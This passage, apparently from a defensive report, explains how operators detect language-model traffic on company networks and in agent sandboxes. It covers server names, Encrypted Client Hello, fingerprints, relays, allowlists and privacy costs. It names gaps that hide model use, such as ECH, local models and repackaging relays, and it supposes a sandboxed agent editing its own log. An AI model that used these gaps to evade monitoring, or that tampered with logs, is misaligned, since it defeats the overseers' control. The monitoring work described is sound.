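The server's name usually resolves the ambiguity. A client normally sends it unencrypted in the first message of a TLS connection, so that a server hosting several sites can select the right one. The name is strong evidence of the destination but much weaker evidence that the client is calling a model, because some destinations also serve other traffic. Eight entries in the Canale and Soulis catalogue do so, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

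The same first message also contains the encryption options the client offers, which the JA3 and JA4 methods condense into a short fingerprint. Canale and Soulis describe these fingerprints as characterizing the software library behind a connection. The operator can use a fingerprint to recognize that a Python program, not a browser, contacted an unfamiliar server, but can't use it to distinguish an agent from its twin, because both use the same library.

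Each signal therefore answers a different part of the operator's question:

| Signal | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | Which service the client asked for | Whether a model answered |
| DNS lookup | Which names the client looked up beforehand | Which lookup belongs to which connection |
| Network address | Who runs the network, and sometimes which service | Which of many services at a shared address |
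| Client fingerprint | What kind of software opened the connection | What that software was doing |
| Sizes and times | Whether the response resembles a model stream | Who sent it, and whether the call was allowed |

Services that agents use often share addresses. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other software. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 remote tool servers from two public registries and found that 85.5% of the reachable ones were on Cloudflare's network. An address alone is therefore weak evidence of which agent service a client is using. The figure covers only tool servers, so it doesn't show where model services are hosted.

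### When the client encrypts the server's name

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), the extension that hides the server's name, became an internet standard in March 2026. The standard, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes two opening messages, one inside the other. The client first obtains a public key, usually through DNS. It encrypts the real message, including the server's name, and places it inside an outer message that names only the company in front of the server. An observer can identify that company but not which of its customers' sites the client wants.

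Rescorla and colleagues caution that ECH alone does not conceal the server, because unencrypted DNS queries and network addresses can still reveal it. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026), a study of attackers who store encrypted traffic to read it years later, makes the same point about addresses. Hiding a service's name achieves little if the service has its own address. If it shares a large network with other sites, the observer has to rely on packet sizes and times, which identify the target only with some probability and take considerable computation to analyze.

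So the spread of ECH would make traffic analysis more valuable to an operator, but ECH has spread unevenly. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, scanned 13.4 million domain names in February 2025 and found ECH on 8.2% of them. Cloudflare accounted for 99.99% of those. In Firefox data from April to September 2025, about one in five users made at least one ECH connection a day, but these connections were a tiny share of the total. There were roughly 180 million a day, compared with more than 60 billion that carried a dummy version of the extension, which browsers add so that networks can't single out the real one.

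Programs other than browsers lag further behind. According to Hajda and colleagues, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did not support ECH in early 2026, while the Go language's library did. They also found many sites where ECH protected the main domain but failed on a subdomain, and "api" was the third most common label among those subdomains. They did not count model services separately. Their findings suggest that many agents' calls still carried a readable server name when the standard came out, though all their measurements of actual use predate it.

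Client fingerprinting should mostly still work with ECH, because the outer message stays readable and lists its own encryption options. However, the same program may have a different fingerprint with ECH than without it.

Rescorla and colleagues note that a company can also disable ECH by policy on machines it manages, if the client software honours the setting. If the company runs the DNS service for those machines, it could keep them from getting the published keys they need to use ECH. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (2026), a draft that lacks the authority of the ECH standard, discusses how hiding the name affects threat detection and content filtering in companies and schools.

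### An order of evidence for a company network

On an open company network, where staff may visit almost any site, it makes sense to start with the evidence that is easiest to gather and explain. The gateway first compares each connection's server name, DNS lookup and address with a list of approved services and a list of known model services. It sets aside connections to approved services. A connection to a known but unapproved model service deserves attention whatever its packet sizes and timing, though these can help show whether a model answered or someone merely opened the provider's documentation.

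Traffic analysis is most useful for the connections on neither list. The operator can remove destinations that a person has already investigated and found harmless, then rank the rest by the detector's score. This step raised precision from 4.5% to 49% in the example of 10,000 connections. However, the operator will miss any model stream that goes to a destination wrongly marked as harmless. Those judgements should therefore expire after a few months and apply to a specific service rather than a whole shared network.

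A high score on an unknown destination is a reason to look further. A client fingerprint that matches a scripting library instead of a browser slightly strengthens the case. Several high-scoring responses on different days strengthen it more, unless the destination is a dashboard. After that, the operator needs evidence from the machine itself. Canale and Soulis note that standard Windows logging can record which program looked up a model service's name and what it started next. They did not test this, but continuous logging would also catch programs that a periodic scan misses.

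Canale and Soulis's own tool never blocks anything. It shows the user a notice that the software isn't approved and records that the user has seen it. They argue that most people who run unapproved agents mean no harm and may not know that a policy exists. This is a sensible response to uncertain evidence, because a mistaken notice does far less harm than a mistaken block. Mistaken notices still do some harm, and Canale and Soulis expect people to stop trusting a detector that interrupts them every time they build software.

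### An order of evidence for a sandbox

A sandbox with an allowlist, by contrast, forbids every destination the operator has not approved. An attempt to reach a forbidden destination is enough to justify an alarm, and the operator can block it without knowing whether a model would have answered.

The allowlist should use server names where possible, because approving a tool server by its address on a shared network may also let the agent reach thousands of unrelated services at that address. ECH causes less trouble here than on an open network. The readable outer name belongs to the hosting company (cloudflare-ech.com for Cloudflare), so a strict allowlist will block the connection unless the operator has added that name.

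What remains is traffic to approved destinations, most of which may be the agent's own permitted model calls. Take an invented sandbox with 2,000 responses in a day:

| Responses | Number | Alarms at 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permitted model calls | 1,900 | 1,805 |
| Forbidden model calls | 2 | 1.9 |
| Other permitted traffic | 98 | 1 |

When the detector raises an alarm, it is almost always right that a model answered, but only about one alarm in a thousand involves a forbidden call. If the operator could exclude permitted calls first, about two alarms in three would involve a forbidden call.

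Matching individual calls to permitted requests is safer than ignoring all traffic to the permitted provider, which would also discard any forbidden call to that provider, perhaps to another of its models or through another account. The program that runs the agent logs the start and end of each permitted request, and the operator compares the log with the responses detected at the gateway. If the log lists 1,900 requests and the gateway recorded 1,902 responses from the provider, two need an explanation. Some unmatched responses will be automatic retries or errors in splitting the traffic. The log has to be kept outside the sandbox so that the agent can't edit it.

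Matching gets difficult when the agent runs several requests at once over one connection. It is simpler for the operator to run a relay outside the sandbox and send all permitted calls through it. The relay holds the account key, records every request and is the only route to a model on the allowlist. The agent then has no legitimate reason to contact a model service directly.

The detector can then focus on the other approved destinations, such as code repositories, package registries and tool servers. Their normal traffic is far less varied than a whole company's. The operator can record it in advance and estimate a false-positive rate for each destination. A long run of small messages from a package registry would be unusual enough to justify pausing the agent. The same run from a tool server would be harder to interpret, because the tool may stream its own output or use a language model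 internally. The operator has to decide whether the ban covers models inside approved tools before treating an alarm about one as a violation.

### When no alarm sounds

A lack of alarms is only weak evidence that no one on a network is using a language model. The streaming pattern is absent when the server sends its reply whole, and it never crosses the network when the model runs locally. A relay that repackages the traffic may make the pattern unrecognizable, and heavy batching can leave too few messages to judge. Recall measured on streamed test calls applies only to calls of that kind. If such calls made up 60% of all model use on a network, a detector with 95% recall on them would find 57% of the total.

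High overall accuracy can hide missed detections. The classifiers that were right about more than 90% of agent runs still missed most of the malicious ones. Every report from Canale and Soulis's tool lists the sources it could not read, so that nobody mistakes a missing finding for an absence of agents. A gateway report could likewise state how many connections had no readable server name, how many responses were too short to score, and which machines were away from the network that day.

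### The cost in privacy

Traffic analysis is a form of surveillance even when it decrypts nothing, and it covers everyone on the network, including people who never use a model. A presence detector needs the sequence of packet sizes and times, and McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topic of a conversation from the same data. If a company stores these sequences to train its detector, the company or anyone else who obtains them could later use them to find out what its staff asked about.

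Storing less reduces the risk. Once the detector has scored a response, the operator can keep the score, the destination and a few totals, and delete the full sequence. Training data can come from test accounts and volunteers rather than the whole staff.

Even a bare list of alarms can reveal a person's work patterns. Canale and Soulis observe that hourly findings about one person's computer form a timeline of when that person works with an agent. They discuss the law as it applies to their own tool, which runs on laptops, but much of it would presumably apply to a gateway too. Under European data protection law, they expect an employer to rely on its legitimate interest in security rather than on consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. The employer must also limit collection to what the purpose requires and tell staff about it. In France, a company with at least 50 employees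 has to consult its works council before introducing a technique that can monitor their activity.

A sandbox that contains only an agent and test data raises few of these concerns. They do apply if the agent works on behalf of real people, because the timing and length of its model calls may reflect what those people asked it to do.
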